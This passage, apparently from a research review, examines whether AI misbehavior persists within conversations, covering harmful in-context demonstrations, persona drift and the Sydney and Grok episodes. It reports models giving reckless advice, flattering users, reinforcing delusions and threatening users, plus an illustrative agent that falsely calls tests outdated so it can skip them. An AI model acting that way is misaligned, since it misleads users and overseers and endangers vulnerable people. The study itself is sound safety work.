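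Simhi and colleagues also looked for persistence inside the models, and they describe a model as "geometrically trapped" by its past. They examined internal representations, the long lists of numbers a model computes as it processes text. They averaged the representations at the start of each answer separately for turns with and without a given behavior, then measured the angle between the two averages. They report angles of 42 to 52 degrees for refusal, 22 to 25 degrees for sycophancy and about 11 degrees for factual errors. Behaviors with larger angles also tended to persist more from turn to turn, with a rank correlation of 0.78, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

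The trap may be partly an artifact of where the researchers measured it. Refusals tend to open with stock phrases, so the representations at the start of a refusal would differ from those of an ordinary answer even if nothing kept the model refusing. The data also suggest that the angle alone is not enough to cause the persistence, because shuffling the questions removed most of it but left the angles about the same.

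The most relevant figures for stronger models concern sycophancy. When users proposed wrong answers, a model's agreement with one barely predicted whether it would agree with the next. The trace, where 1 means no carryover, was 1.05 for GPT-5 with a low level of reasoning and 0.99 for Claude Opus 4.5. When users proposed correct answers, the traces were 1.23 and 1.40, but agreeing with a correct answer does much less harm. These results are reassuring about one mild form of misconduct, but they do not show that reasoning prevented carryover, because Simhi and colleagues did not run GPT-5 without reasoning.

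Serious misconduct might persist more than arithmetic errors do, because it is stronger evidence about who is writing. Careful people sometimes get sums wrong, but an honest assistant almost never lies on purpose. Suppose the careful writer in the earlier example errs once in 10,000 sums instead of once in 100. After one error, the writer is almost certainly the careless one, and even after ten correct sums, the predicted chance of an error on the next sum is still about 27 percent. By this reasoning, the rarer a bad output is, the harder it is for good outputs to offset it. However, misconduct might also persist less than arithmetic errors, because developers train assistants directly against lying and sabotage, and that training may hold even when the context suggests a dishonest writer. Experiments that place harmful turns in the context as examples test this more directly.

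Reasoning might also protect less well against misconduct than against errors. A model can work out the correct value of a running sum without trusting its earlier replies. But an agent deciding whether to keep skipping the billing tests may reasonably check the history for its earlier decision, where it will find its own false statement that the tests are out of date. Reasoning could break the pattern if the agent checks the tests themselves, but if it reasons from that statement, it could just as easily produce a better argument for skipping them.

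## Harmful turns as unintended examples in the context

If a prompt contains three English words with their French translations and then a fourth English word, a language model will usually supply the French, even though nobody has told it to translate and its weights haven't changed. Researchers call this in-context learning and call the examples demonstrations. Developers rely on it when they open a context with a few ideal exchanges between a user and an assistant.

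Each turn in a conversation history pairs a request with an answer, as those exchanges do, so the history can act as a set of unintended demonstrations. Once the coding assistant has falsely called the billing tests out of date, its context contains one example of dishonest help, and if it does something similar an hour later, there are two. Such turns might accumulate until the model treats them as a guide to how the assistant behaves in this conversation, even on unrelated subjects.

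### How the effect grows with the number of examples

In 2024, Anil, Durmus and colleagues found that the effect of harmful demonstrations grows with their number along a power law, so each doubling of the number multiplies the effect by the same factor.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, explain such growth as accumulating evidence about which character is answering. They gave models with 7 to 9 billion weights up to 128 yes-or-no answers that fitted a character, such as a psychopath, and measured the chance that the next answer would fit it too. The chance rose slowly, then steeply, and then leveled off. Their formula for N examples is

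log odds of the character = b + γN^(1−α)

Here b is the starting level, γ is the weight of the evidence, and α reduces the contribution of later examples. The full model, which also covers direct changes to a language model's internal activity, had a correlation of 0.98 with Llama-3.1-8B's behavior.

Safety training might lower b, γ or both. In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after its training as an assistant. The training had lowered the starting probability of harmful behavior, but examples brought it back no less readily. On this evidence, training delays the steep part of the curve without removing it. But the result comes from one small, older model, and Arora and colleagues found that non-Bayesian curves fitted about as well as their own.

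To illustrate such a curve with invented numbers, suppose a conversation gains one harmful turn at a time. The chance of a harmful turn starts at one in 10,000, γ is 2, α is 0.5, and good turns have no effect.

| Harmful turns so far | Chance that the next turn is harmful | Average wait for another |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 10,000 turns |
| 1 | 0.07% | 1,350 turns |
| 2 | 0.17% | 590 turns |
| 5 | 0.9% | 115 turns |
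| 10 | 5% | 19 turns |
| 20 | 43% | 2 turns |

The first harmful turn makes another about seven times as likely, but the chance of a second one in the next 100 turns is still only 7 percent. On average, the tenth comes about 2,750 turns after the first, and the twentieth about 80 turns after the tenth. Most chats would end long before harmful turns became that frequent. An instance would reach that point much sooner if something else produced several harmful turns close together, such as a persistent user or a task that repeats the same temptation. A long-running agent could also reach it by chance alone.

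### From narrow bad advice to broad misbehavior

Bigelow and colleagues measured whether a model continued the behavior in the examples. A more alarming possibility is that the model starts misbehaving in other ways. This spread is called emergent misalignment, and researchers first saw it after fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrow set of data. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes a model that praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice after researchers fine-tuned it to write insecure code.

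*Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) followed up a finding by Afonin and colleagues (2025) that narrow examples in the context can have a similar effect without any change to the weights. Afonin and colleagues explained this effect as a conflict between safety and following the context, and instructions to prioritize the context made the effect stronger.

Liu and colleagues showed Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro eight examples of an assistant giving reckless financial advice, then asked it one of 64 questions, most of them about other things. They repeated this with ten different sets of eight examples. Gemini gave misaligned answers 30.6 percent of the time after the financial examples and 32.3 percent after examples of reckless advice about extreme sports. Leaving out every question related to money, physical risk, health or crime barely changed the results. In a later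 test with new questions, Gemini advised someone who felt isolated after moving abroad to cut off all contact with friends and family back home.

The effect varied greatly between models. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers after eight examples, as judged by another model, Claude Opus 4.8.

| Model | After bad financial advice | After false factual claims | Answers behind each figure |
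|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30.6 | about 16 | 640 and 256 |
| Grok 4.1 | 10.9 | 12.5 | 128 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1.6 | 6.2 | 128 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 0 | 32 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 0 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0 | 0 | 32 |

Finding no misaligned answers in 32 attempts is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model with a true rate of 9 percent would still produce that result about one time in 20.

The column for false claims is relevant to the experiments on error histories. Liu and colleagues included these claims as a false but not harmful comparison, yet the claims still led the two most susceptible models to give misaligned answers. Plain errors in the context may therefore affect a model's alignment as well as its accuracy.

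Neither the size of the model nor the number of examples had a simple effect. Open models with 7 to 72 billion weights showed no consistent effect at any size, even with 128 examples, and mostly refused or became incoherent. With financial advice, Gemini's rate was about 40 percent after two examples, stayed there up to eight, and fell to 8 percent after 64 as refusals became more common. The rate therefore did not keep rising with more examples, but Liu and colleagues ran this comparison with only one set, so the fall may reflect the particular examples added or the length of the prompt. A well-trained model may also be more likely to detect a problem in a long series of reckless answers than in two or three.

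### Whether the assistant's own history counts as an example

In those tests, the examples formed a block of text with a space left for the next answer, in effect prompting the model to continue. When Liu and colleagues presented the same harmful answers as documents to consult, Gemini's rate fell below 1 percent. A real harmful turn is part of the conversation, so it matches neither format.

Liu and colleagues therefore also put the eight harmful answers into the history as earlier assistant turns and asked unrelated questions. When the user didn't ask the model to continue in the same way, Gemini's rate was 4.8 percent after financial advice and 1 percent after sports advice, and Grok's was zero after both. When the user did ask, Gemini's rates rose to 52 and 46 percent, and Grok's to 35 and 19 percent. In terms of the two-state chain, an instance with eight harmful turns in its history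 recovered on the next unrelated question at least 95 percent of the time, as long as the user didn't ask it to continue.

This is the best evidence against the idea that a few harmful turns are enough to corrupt a conversation, but the experiment was too small to settle the question for very rare misbehavior. Each of those figures rests on 105 answers, so even a result of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3.5 percent. For a model that normally misbehaves once in 10,000 turns, a rate of 1 percent would be a hundredfold increase.

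The questions were also unrelated to the harmful turns. Simhi and colleagues' results on refusals suggest that a request similar to one the assistant has already mishandled could be riskier.

Ordinary users sometimes ask for continuation, too. A programmer may say "do the rest the same way" after the first three files, and an agent's instructions may include following the conventions of earlier work. The experiment used a far more explicit request to keep the attitude and decision rule of the earlier answers. It is an open question whether innocent requests have any of the same effect, but they seem more relevant to deployed assistants than the explicit one.

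### How planted turns differ from real ones

Planted examples are uniform, whereas a real conversation with a rare bad turn contains far more good turns than bad ones. In the main experiment, all eight examples came from one subject and showed the same recklessness, with no good answers among them. Even so, the choice of examples mattered. With financial advice, the gap between demonstrations and documents ranged from 11 to 41 percentage points across the ten sets.

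Bigelow and colleagues' account implies that good turns should help, because each example is evidence against any character that would not have produced it. But they did not test histories that mix good and bad turns. One rare bad turn could outweigh many good ones, as in the example of the careful and careless writers, especially since a good turn spent formatting a table is almost no evidence about honesty.

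One experiment by Liu and colleagues resembled a mixed history, though it used documents instead of assistant turns. When every document contained bad financial advice and the prompt asked Gemini to continue in the same way, about two thirds of its answers were misaligned. When a search drew the documents from a collection that was half harmful and half safe, the rate was 2.7 percent, or 13 percent counting incoherent answers. The two tests differed in other ways, so the safe documents may not explain the whole drop.

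Dilution may also hide a problem without removing it. *Conditional misalignment* examined several remedies for harmful fine-tuning data, including mixing it with a larger amount of benign data. Models could then appear safe in ordinary tests but still misbehave when the prompt contained cues from the harmful data. If the same happens within a context, good turns might prevent misbehavior on most requests but not on those that resemble the assistant's earlier harmful turns.

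Planted text may also seem foreign to the model. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with harmless preferences, such as preferring independent games to blockbusters. The researchers chose questions that a model always answered the same way, inserted the opposite answer as the assistant's own words, and later asked the model whether any of its earlier text came from someone else. Claude Opus 4.5 caught 9 to 35 percent of the insertions, depending on the method, and never flagged an unaltered conversation. Models almost never mentioned the insertions unless asked.

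Models could still resist inserted text that they didn't identify as foreign. When the inserted text was a complete earlier turn, Opus 4.5 moved away from the inserted preference without calling the turn foreign in 28 percent of cases. Wang and colleagues found that unfamiliar style mainly affected whether a model called the text foreign, while an unusual preference mainly affected whether it returned to its normal answer. A model's own rare lapse would have a familiar style but unusual content. If misconduct works like preferences about games, the model would be unlikely to call the lapse foreign but might well move away from it.

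A model's denial that it wrote a turn is poor evidence that it didn't. Opus 4.5 denied writing 88 percent of the seriously misaligned trajectories that researchers had planted, but the researchers had no comparable trajectories that it had written to check against. Claude Opus 4.6 denied writing most of its own successful work on one set of coding tasks. Some other models were more willing to claim successful work than failures, so they might also deny writing a bad turn that they did write.

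Some evidence suggests that a model's own text influences its later output more strongly than other text does. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) measured entropy, which is low when a model puts nearly all its probability on a few next tokens. In models trained as assistants, entropy was three to four times lower when they continued their own text than when they continued other text. The difference was essentially absent in models with about 2 billion weights and grew with model size. It depended partly on how much probability the model had assigned to the text it had just read.

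A one-in-10,000 reply may contain only one or two surprising tokens, after which the rest follows naturally. Most of the reply would then register as the model's own output, unlike eight answers from a public dataset. A more confident continuation would make a chance recovery less likely, so tests with planted turns could underestimate persistence. But Asvin G. and Lindsey measured confidence, not behavior, so lower entropy after a bad turn could just as well mean that the model is more certain to behave properly.

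### Refusals and corrections as examples in the other direction

If harmful turns can work as examples, good ones should too. When Liu and colleagues told Gemini to continue in the manner of safe answers, it gave no misaligned answers. It also gave none after the eight harmful financial answers when they were labeled as negative examples.

A correction in the history might work like such a label. If the programmer writes "That was wrong, the billing tests are current," the false sentence remains in the context, but as an example of what to avoid. However, the experimenters labeled every harmful answer in advance, whereas a user has to notice the mistake first. The label also only brought Gemini back to its starting rate, which was no misaligned answers in 256 attempts without any examples. Deleting the harmful turns would presumably have worked as well. The starting rate was too low for the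 experiment to show that corrected mistakes make a model safer than a clean history would.

Refusals in the context may also act as examples. The models that Simhi and colleagues tested rarely answered a harmful request just after refusing one, but this may be partly because similar requests tended to follow each other. In Bigelow and colleagues' equations, a refusal would count as evidence against a harmful character, but the researchers did not test this by putting refusals into the history.

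A model's refusal rate may overstate how many refusals enter the conversation history. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes refusals written by the model from blocks by the provider's filters. On a benchmark for refusals of harmless requests, a filter blocked 17.4 percent of prompts to Claude Opus 5, and the model refused another 6.2 percent. Only the model's own refusals can depend on the conversation, and a blocked request may leave nothing in the history for the model to follow later.

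Refusals also change what users do. *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026) found that when a chatbot repeated a refusal word for word, users either escalated or stopped talking to it. If the user escalates, each refusal adds a good example to the context but also prompts a more forceful request. The paper recommends that a chatbot acknowledge the user's position and offer a constructive next step. That response would also be a more useful example in the context than a bare refusal, because it could suit later requests that the assistant should help with.

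## Persona drift in long conversations

An assistant can also start to misbehave because the persona that shapes all its replies has changed, even if its earlier replies contain no misbehavior to copy. Suppose the programmer and the coding assistant have chatted amiably all afternoon, and by evening the assistant praises weak code, agrees with every guess and approves an untested release.

Persona drift is a model's gradual move, during a conversation, away from the assistant character its developers trained it to show. It affects more of the model's behavior than a copied error does. An assistant that keeps repeating its false sentence about the billing tests may be reliable on every other subject, and deleting that sentence may be enough to fix it. An assistant that has drifted may answer differently even on subjects that haven't come up yet, and there may be no single sentence in its history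 whose deletion would fix the problem.

A model can drift because the assistant is only one of the characters it can play. Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear* explains that a model has no default personality until developers train it to play one character all the time. Li and colleagues found in 2024 that LLaMA-2-70B drifted significantly from an assigned persona within eight rounds of conversation.

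### The Assistant Axis

Persona drift is hard to measure from text alone because a character shows itself in many ways at once. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for drift inside three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B). A model's activations are the numbers it computes as it processes text. They can be treated as a point in space, so the difference between two average activations is a direction.

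The researchers wrote instructions for 275 roles, from editor and consultant to ghost and leviathan. Each role answered 240 questions under five differently worded instructions, which gave 1,200 answers per role. Another model judged whether each answer really took on the role, and the researchers averaged the activations over the answers that did. They also recorded the model answering the same questions as itself. The Assistant Axis is then

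v = (average activation as the Assistant) − (average activation across the fully adopted roles)

A reply's position on the axis is the projection of its activations h onto v, written ⟨h, v⟩. A high value means the model's internal state resembles its ordinary assistant state, and a low value means it resembles its state during role-play.

The Assistant Axis does not appear to be arbitrary, even though any two sets of answers differ in some direction. Using only the role averages, Lu and colleagues found the direction along which the roles varied most, and the default Assistant sat almost at one end of it. This direction was also similar to the Assistant Axis, with a cosine similarity above 0.71 in the middle layer of each model (1 means the same direction and 0 an unrelated one).

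Moving the activations also changed behavior. When Qwen was told to act as a debugger and asked its name, it normally replied that it was Qwen. But when the researchers pushed its activations away from the Assistant end, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a developer with over a decade of experience.

The axis is probably not the only direction that would work. *Many Are My Names* (2026) builds a similar one and uses it only as a measurement scale. In that paper, strengthening internal features associated with storytelling moved a model toward the role-play end of the scale, which suggests that leaving the Assistant character is partly like starting to write a story.

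### Which conversations cause drift

Lu and colleagues then followed the three models through conversations about coding, writing, emotional problems and the nature of AI. For each domain they invented five users with 20 topics each, and a stronger model played the user for up to 15 turns. In coding and writing, the models drifted slightly but stayed in the Assistant's usual range. In the therapy-like and philosophical conversations, they ended up much further from that range. The pattern was the same whether GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Kimi K2 played the user.

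Requests for checklists, technical explanations and edits kept the models near the Assistant end. Models moved away from it when users disclosed distress, asked for writing in a particular voice, or pressed the model to stop hedging and describe its own experience. This may be because a checklist is the kind of reply a competent assistant would write, while a reply to someone who is grieving could equally well come from a close friend.

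The researchers also tried to predict a reply's position from the meaning of the user's latest message alone. The message explained 53 to 77 percent of the variation in position, but only about 10 percent of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. They conclude that a model's position depends mostly on the latest message and much less on its previous position. If so, the drift lasts largely because the user keeps sending messages that cause it, and it would end when the user changed the subject.

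The data don't quite support that conclusion. A conversation that contains a message about grief is probably about grief throughout, so the prediction could succeed even if the accumulated history caused most of the drift. Sending the late message to a fresh instance would separate the effect of the message from the effect of the history.

One case study suggests that recovery can be quick. The user's first message told Qwen to play a broker who helps with insider trading, and Qwen moved far from the Assistant end and gave unethical advice. After a series of ordinary requests for explanations, its position returned to the normal range, even though the harmful turns were still in its context. When the user then asked for help with a fake passport, Qwen refused in half of the attempts.

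### Long coding sessions

Fifteen turns is short for a coding agent, which may work for hours. In *CONTEXTECHO*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 real work sessions from volunteers, 48 of them software engineering. The sessions had up to 2,484 user turns. At chosen points, the researchers copied the conversation and, in the copy, told the model to set the coding aside and asked it an unrelated question, such as which programming language it liked best. They then discarded the copy so that the question could not affect the session.

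A judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how closely it kept to a cautious assistant manner. The drift gap is the same model's score after meaningless filler text of equal length, minus this score. For example, a model has drifted if it says it has no preferences after the filler but names Python as its favorite after the coding session.

Of 23 models from 10 organizations put through one session of 1,242 turns and 9,643 agent steps, 17 had a gap of at least 0.3 points. Claude Haiku 4.5's gap averaged 0.83, while Claude Opus 4.1's stayed close to zero. Neither a model's developer nor whether it used reasoning predicted how much it would drift. In a later extension, Claude Opus 5 had a gap of 1.20 and GPT-6 had almost none, so newer models do not always drift less.

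The drift was already present a tenth of the way through the 57 sessions and declined mildly afterwards, so it didn't build up with length. Compaction did not reliably remove it. Over 169 compactions, the gap changed by an average of −0.03 points. But the average gap in these sessions was only 0.165 points, and the researchers had decided beforehand to treat any change under 0.08 as negligible. The result is therefore evidence that compaction doesn't fully reset the drift, but it is less informative about whether compaction partly resets it.

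This is weak evidence that a model's own earlier outputs cause drift. A Claude model wrote the transcript of the main session, so the other companies' models were reading text they had not written. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that drift from a model's own history remains untested for all 23 models. Shuffled sessions and sessions from unrelated projects shifted the answers by a similar amount. The effect therefore seems to come from coding sessions in general, so removing one particular reply in a forking test would probably make little difference.

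The size of the effect is also uncertain. When five models judged answers from the larger set of sessions, their scores differed on whether the average gap was positive, though all five ranked the drifting models in a similar order.

These findings don't necessarily contradict those of Lu and colleagues, who saw little movement in coding conversations. Lu and colleagues measured the models' internal state while the models were helping with code, whereas Ding and colleagues asked personal questions afterwards. An agent could write code in its usual character and still answer a question about its tastes more casually. Ding and colleagues claim only that the manner of the answers changed, not that an underlying persona did.

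### When two models talk to each other

A human user can bring a drifting assistant back by asking for a checklist, but when two models talk to each other, each one's output becomes the other's input and nobody else intervenes. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) studies seven models in 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics. It defines an attractor state as a stable set of behaviors that conversations settle into regardless of topic.

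Researchers represented the meaning of each reply as 384 numbers and subtracted the average for its topic. When a model debated a copy of itself, its replies started close to those of other models and moved toward a separate region over the turns. Repeated runs ended in similar places, and so did conversations without assigned sides.

When different models talked to each other, some shifted toward their partner's behavior more than others. A score of 0 means that a model ends where it would have ended with its own copy, and 1 means that it ends where its partner would have. GPT-4.1 nano averaged 0.67 and Claude Haiku 0.27. Models paired with Claude Haiku commented more on the conversation itself, as Haiku does, and those paired with GPT-4o mini or Qwen 3.5 became more flattering. The final replies also moved far in directions that neither model's usual endpoint explained.

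"Attractor" may be too strong a word. Nardo's absorbing class requires that conversations be hard to move out of a region, and a tendency to end there doesn't show that. A different partner was enough to move most of the models. The models also didn't consistently harden their positions when talking to copies of themselves, and in mixed debates some softened theirs while Grok kept a strong one throughout.

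Ko and Geiping recount a striking case of convergence from Anthropic's 2025 tests of Claude Opus 4. In more than 90 percent of conversations between two copies of the model, the copies moved from discussing philosophy to thanking each other, and then to exchanging symbols. Each reply may have been slightly warmer than the one before it, which would amplify the warmth over the conversation, but nobody has established that this is the cause.

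### Whether drift levels off

In the two-state chain, the share of bad turns settles at a/(a + r) if recovery is possible. Drift is therefore expected to level off, which is reassuring only if that share is low.

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues argue in *Drift No More?* (2025) that drift is generally bounded. They had three open models play customers with set goals, such as changing a flight, and compared each model's next-token probabilities with those of GPT-4.1. They measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become less alike. The divergence stayed within a fairly narrow band from early turns to late ones. Reminding the model of its goal at turns 4 and 7 usually lowered the divergence, although it sometimes rose again.

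Two features of the study limit what it shows about persona. Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1 predict text differently from the first turn, so much of the divergence is probably a standing difference between the two models. The researchers also estimated the level at which drift would settle by fitting the line

change in divergence = a + b × current divergence

(These are not the onset rate and the long-run share from the two-state chain.) They take a negative b to mean that something pulls the model back and that the divergence should settle at −a/b. But random noise also makes b negative, because a lower reading tends to follow an unusually high one even if the underlying divergence is rising steadily. The flat curves are therefore better evidence than the fitted line.

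*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger experiment on drift, in which four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, were told to play a student with ADHD who tells a friend about the school day. The experiment included 1,200 conversations of 28 turns. Every four turns, four judge models rated 18 symptoms, for a total score between 0 and 54. Without any intervention, the score fell from 27.5 to 7.6 and was still falling at the end.

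The researchers compared several ways of re-prompting the model. They repeated the full character description or sent a two-sentence reminder to follow it, either on a fixed schedule or only when the score had moved too far. In another condition, a monitoring model wrote a new instruction about whichever symptoms had faded.

| Intervention | Score at turn 4 | Score at turn 28 | Reduction in later rate of decline |
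|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Reminder, fixed schedule | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Reminder, when drift was detected | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Full description, fixed schedule | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full description, when drift was detected | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Specific instruction, when drift was detected | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

Prompting the models only after they drifted had no clear advantage over prompting them on a fixed schedule. It did not reduce the number of prompts either, because the models drifted so readily that drift triggered prompts about as often as the schedule did, or more often. The content of the prompts mattered more than their timing. However, the 87 percent figure probably overstates the benefit for behavior in general, because the monitor wrote its instructions from the same 18 ratings that the researchers used to score the result.

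The effect of a prompt was also short-lived. Each prompt stayed in the context for only one reply. On the fixed schedule, scores fell by about 5 points over a four-turn interval without a prompt and stayed nearly level over an interval with one. A developer who relies on reminders would presumably have to keep sending them.

The remedy that Ding and colleagues tried has a similar problem. They inserted an exchange of about 78 tokens once, after the coding session. This brought nearly all the models close to the top score, with no measurable decay over the periods tested. But the exchange included a statement that the model had no aesthetic preferences, which is close to giving it the answer to a question about its favorite language. On other output formats, the exchange worked no better than a placebo of similar structure, so Ding and colleagues describe it as a general reset of manner.

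AI companions are products designed to keep one personality over many conversations. In *Best Friends, Not Forever*, Wu (2026) ran 2,008 simulated companion conversations with four models and found that no context or memory setting consistently preserved both the companion's character and its knowledge of the shared history. The results for character varied depending on which model judged them, as they had in the coding sessions.

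Leins and colleagues measured the loss of a character that the prompt had assigned, whereas a developer worries about the loss of the default assistant. If assigned characters tend to fade toward the default, a harmful character that the model picked up from the conversation might fade too. The experiment did not test this, and the model's own recent replies could sustain such a character.

### Harmful, or only different in tone

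Much of the drift in coding sessions seems harmless, such as the assistant saying it likes Python. But Ding and colleagues found some practical problems. When they asked for a single command with no introduction, the four Anthropic models they tested tended to break the format after the real session, and several other models wrote far longer answers. In continued work with tools, however, the real history improved the details of the next tool call, probably because it contained the file names and error messages the model needed.

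Lu and colleagues tested the connection with harm more directly. They put a model into one of the 275 roles with a harmless first question, noted its position on the axis, and then asked for something harmful, such as advice on a ransomware attack. They created 2,750 openings and followed each with 440 harmful requests. Models near the Assistant end very rarely complied. Across the openings, the correlation between distance from the Assistant end and the rate of harmful replies was 0.39 to 0.52, so position accounted for roughly 15 to 27 percent of the variation.

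Much of the rest depended on which character the model had adopted. An angel and a demon were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful replies. Distance from the Assistant is therefore better understood as a loss of protection than as a measure of malice. The experiment assigned the roles in the first turn, so it doesn't show how often gradual drift ends in a harmful character.

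The case studies show that persona drift can lead to harmful responses. In one, a simulated user became convinced that they were uncovering a new kind of AI mind. Qwen hedged at first, but by the time the user mentioned that their family was worried, it was assuring the user that they were "touching the edges of something real." In another, Llama gradually presented itself as a companion to a distressed user and finally endorsed the user's wish to leave the world behind, without treating this as an emergency. The researchers built these conversations to look for such failures, so the case studies don't show how often the failures occur in ordinary use.

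In both cases the model did harm through its tone. Warmth and agreement do little damage when the user wants an opinion on programming languages, but they are dangerous when the user asks whether they are losing touch with reality. These situations can't be told apart by a score for assistant-like manner, and a low score in a coding session is poor evidence that the agent would sabotage the code.

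### Limiting movement along the axis

Lu and colleagues also tried to prevent drift by acting on the activations themselves. Their method, activation capping, sets a floor τ on the position along the axis and applies the following change at several neighboring layers of the model:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here v is the axis scaled to length 1. If the floor is 10 and a token's position is 12, the minimum is zero and nothing changes. If the position is 7, the formula adds 3 units in the Assistant direction, which brings the position up to 10.

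In tests on Qwen and Llama with prompts that assign a harmful persona, capping cut harmful replies by nearly 60 percent, or "roughly 50%" in Anthropic's summary. It did not lower overall performance on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. These attacks had succeeded at least 65 percent of the time in every model, so about a quarter would still succeed even with the larger reduction. When the researchers replayed the two troubling conversations with the same user messages, the capped models stayed supportive but expressed doubt about the delusion and encouraged contact with other people.

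Capping is gentler than pushing every reply toward the Assistant, which Anthropic warns could damage a model's abilities. Still, the floor was close to the average position of ordinary Assistant replies, so capping probably shifts many harmless replies slightly too. Capping also requires access to the model's activations, which developers who use a model through an API normally lack. Lu and colleagues did not test the method on frontier models or on models that reason before answering.

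A floor set in one language may also be wrong in another. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, recomputed the axis for Qwen3-32B in 31 languages. The other axes' cosine similarity to the English axis ranged from 0.91 for Spanish to 0.38 for Swahili. In all 30 non-English languages, the model's default state lay below the floor that Lu and colleagues set using English. Capping would therefore alter the model's ordinary replies in those languages even when it had not drifted, and the change would tend to be largest in languages with the least text online.

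## Bing's Sydney in 2023 and Grok in July 2025

Researchers staged most of the conversations that went wrong in the drift experiments, but in two well-known episodes chatbots misbehaved with real users. In February 2023, Microsoft added a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology to its Bing search engine. The chatbot sometimes called itself Sydney and threatened or wooed the people testing it. In July 2025, Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Hitler on the social network X and called itself "MechaHitler". Both episodes look like bad behavior that persisted, but neither company has published a controlled comparison that would show whether earlier outputs caused later ones.

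### Kevin Roose's conversation with Sydney

On the night of February 14, 2023, Sydney talked for two hours with Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist. The newspaper published the transcript, which runs to about 10,000 words and is the fullest record of Sydney. Pringle (2023) recounts in *‘I want to be alive 😈’* that the chatbot behaved well at first. For example, it told Roose that it refused requests for jokes about people's religion or ethnicity.

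The chatbot's behavior changed when Roose asked about its "shadow self", the psychologist Carl Jung's term for the part of a person hidden from the world. It wrote that it wanted to be free, powerful and alive. It listed destructive acts it might carry out, such as hacking websites, then called Roose manipulative for asking. Later it told him its name was Sydney and that it was in love with him.

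It is hard to say which of these replies began the misbehavior. The talk of hacking was alarming, but Roose had invited it, and he told Thompson (2023), in *Bing Chatbot Gone Wild*, that he was testing the chatbot's limits. The declaration of love is a better candidate because he hadn't asked for one. When he said he was happily married, the chatbot insisted he wasn't. He tried to change the subject, but it kept returning to its obsession with him, according to The Washington Post's *Microsoft's AI chatbot might love you or hate you*. Roose recalled that the declarations filled about the last third of the conversation, until he gave up and ended the chat.

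The recovery rate in this conversation was evidently low, but one unbroken run is weak evidence of how low it was. Even with a recovery rate of 14 percent per turn, about one episode in 20 would last at least 20 more turns. Also, Roose's conversation became famous because it went so badly. Microsoft had testers in more than 169 countries, and some would probably have had a long bad episode even if most episodes were short.

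### What a fork would have tested

In the forking test, the model would write a new reply in place of the first declaration of love. The transcript is only one branch of that experiment, but it is evidence against the rival explanation that each bad reply was just a response to the user's latest message. Roose's messages changed and the declarations continued, so something earlier in the context was probably sustaining them.

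That could have been the first declaration, the talk of a shadow self, or Roose's questions about the chatbot's wishes, and only the missing branch could show which.

The technology newsletter Stratechery describes some informal tests. Its author sent the chatbot prompts that other users had reported, but this never seemed to reproduce the behavior. The prompts alone may therefore not have been enough, although Microsoft could have changed the chatbot in the meantime. He eventually brought out Sydney through long conversations, and noticed that the chatbot was much more likely to return to ordinary Bing if it ran a web search.

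Roose's attempts to change the subject altered only the user's side of the conversation, while a search also changed the chatbot's latest reply. If the observation is right, it suggests that the chatbot's own replies helped sustain Sydney. But it is one user's impression from a few sessions, and the web text that a search adds could have had the same effect. Starting a new session brought back ordinary Bing, and the author had to coax Sydney out again.

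The behavior was also far from rare. The chatbot compared Matt O'Brien, an Associated Press reporter, to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin, according to GBH's *Microsoft's new AI chatbot has been saying some crazy and unhinged things* (2023). In another reported exchange, which the Post could not verify, a user asked where the second *Avatar* film was showing, and the chatbot insisted that it was still 2022 and demanded an apology. Fortune (2023) reported that Sydney had unsettled users before the launch.

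A model that behaves this way with so many people already starts misbehaving often. The Roose transcript is good evidence that bad behavior can persist within a conversation, but it is little help in judging whether a well-trained assistant would keep misbehaving after a one-in-10,000 bad output.

### Microsoft's limits on conversation length

In *The new Bing & Edge*, a review of the first week of testing, Microsoft acknowledged that the chatbot could become repetitive or adopt an unintended tone in sessions of 15 or more questions. It explained that very long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes reflected the user's tone. Microsoft added that this took a lot of prompting, so most people wouldn't encounter it. Kevin Scott, the company's chief technology officer, also emphasized the user's part, saying that the further a user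 teases the model "down a hallucinatory path", the further it gets from reality (quoted in Mollman, 2023).

On February 17, in another post headed *The new Bing & Edge*, Microsoft limited conversations to five turns, after which the user had to start a new topic with a cleared context. The company said that only about 1 percent of conversations had 50 or more messages. It soon began to relax the limits, first in *The new Bing and Edge increasing limits on chat sessions*. Pureinfotech's *Microsoft ups Bing AI chats per session and day limits* (2023) tracked the later increases, and Tech Newsday's *Microsoft increases Bing Chat's session limit* (2023) reported that a Microsoft vice president had confirmed the last one.

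| Date in 2023 | Turns per session | Turns per day |
|---|---|---|
| February 17 | 5 | 50 |
| Late February | 6 | 60 |
| March 8 | 10 | 120 |
| Mid-March | 15 | 150 |
| March 25 | 20 | 200 |

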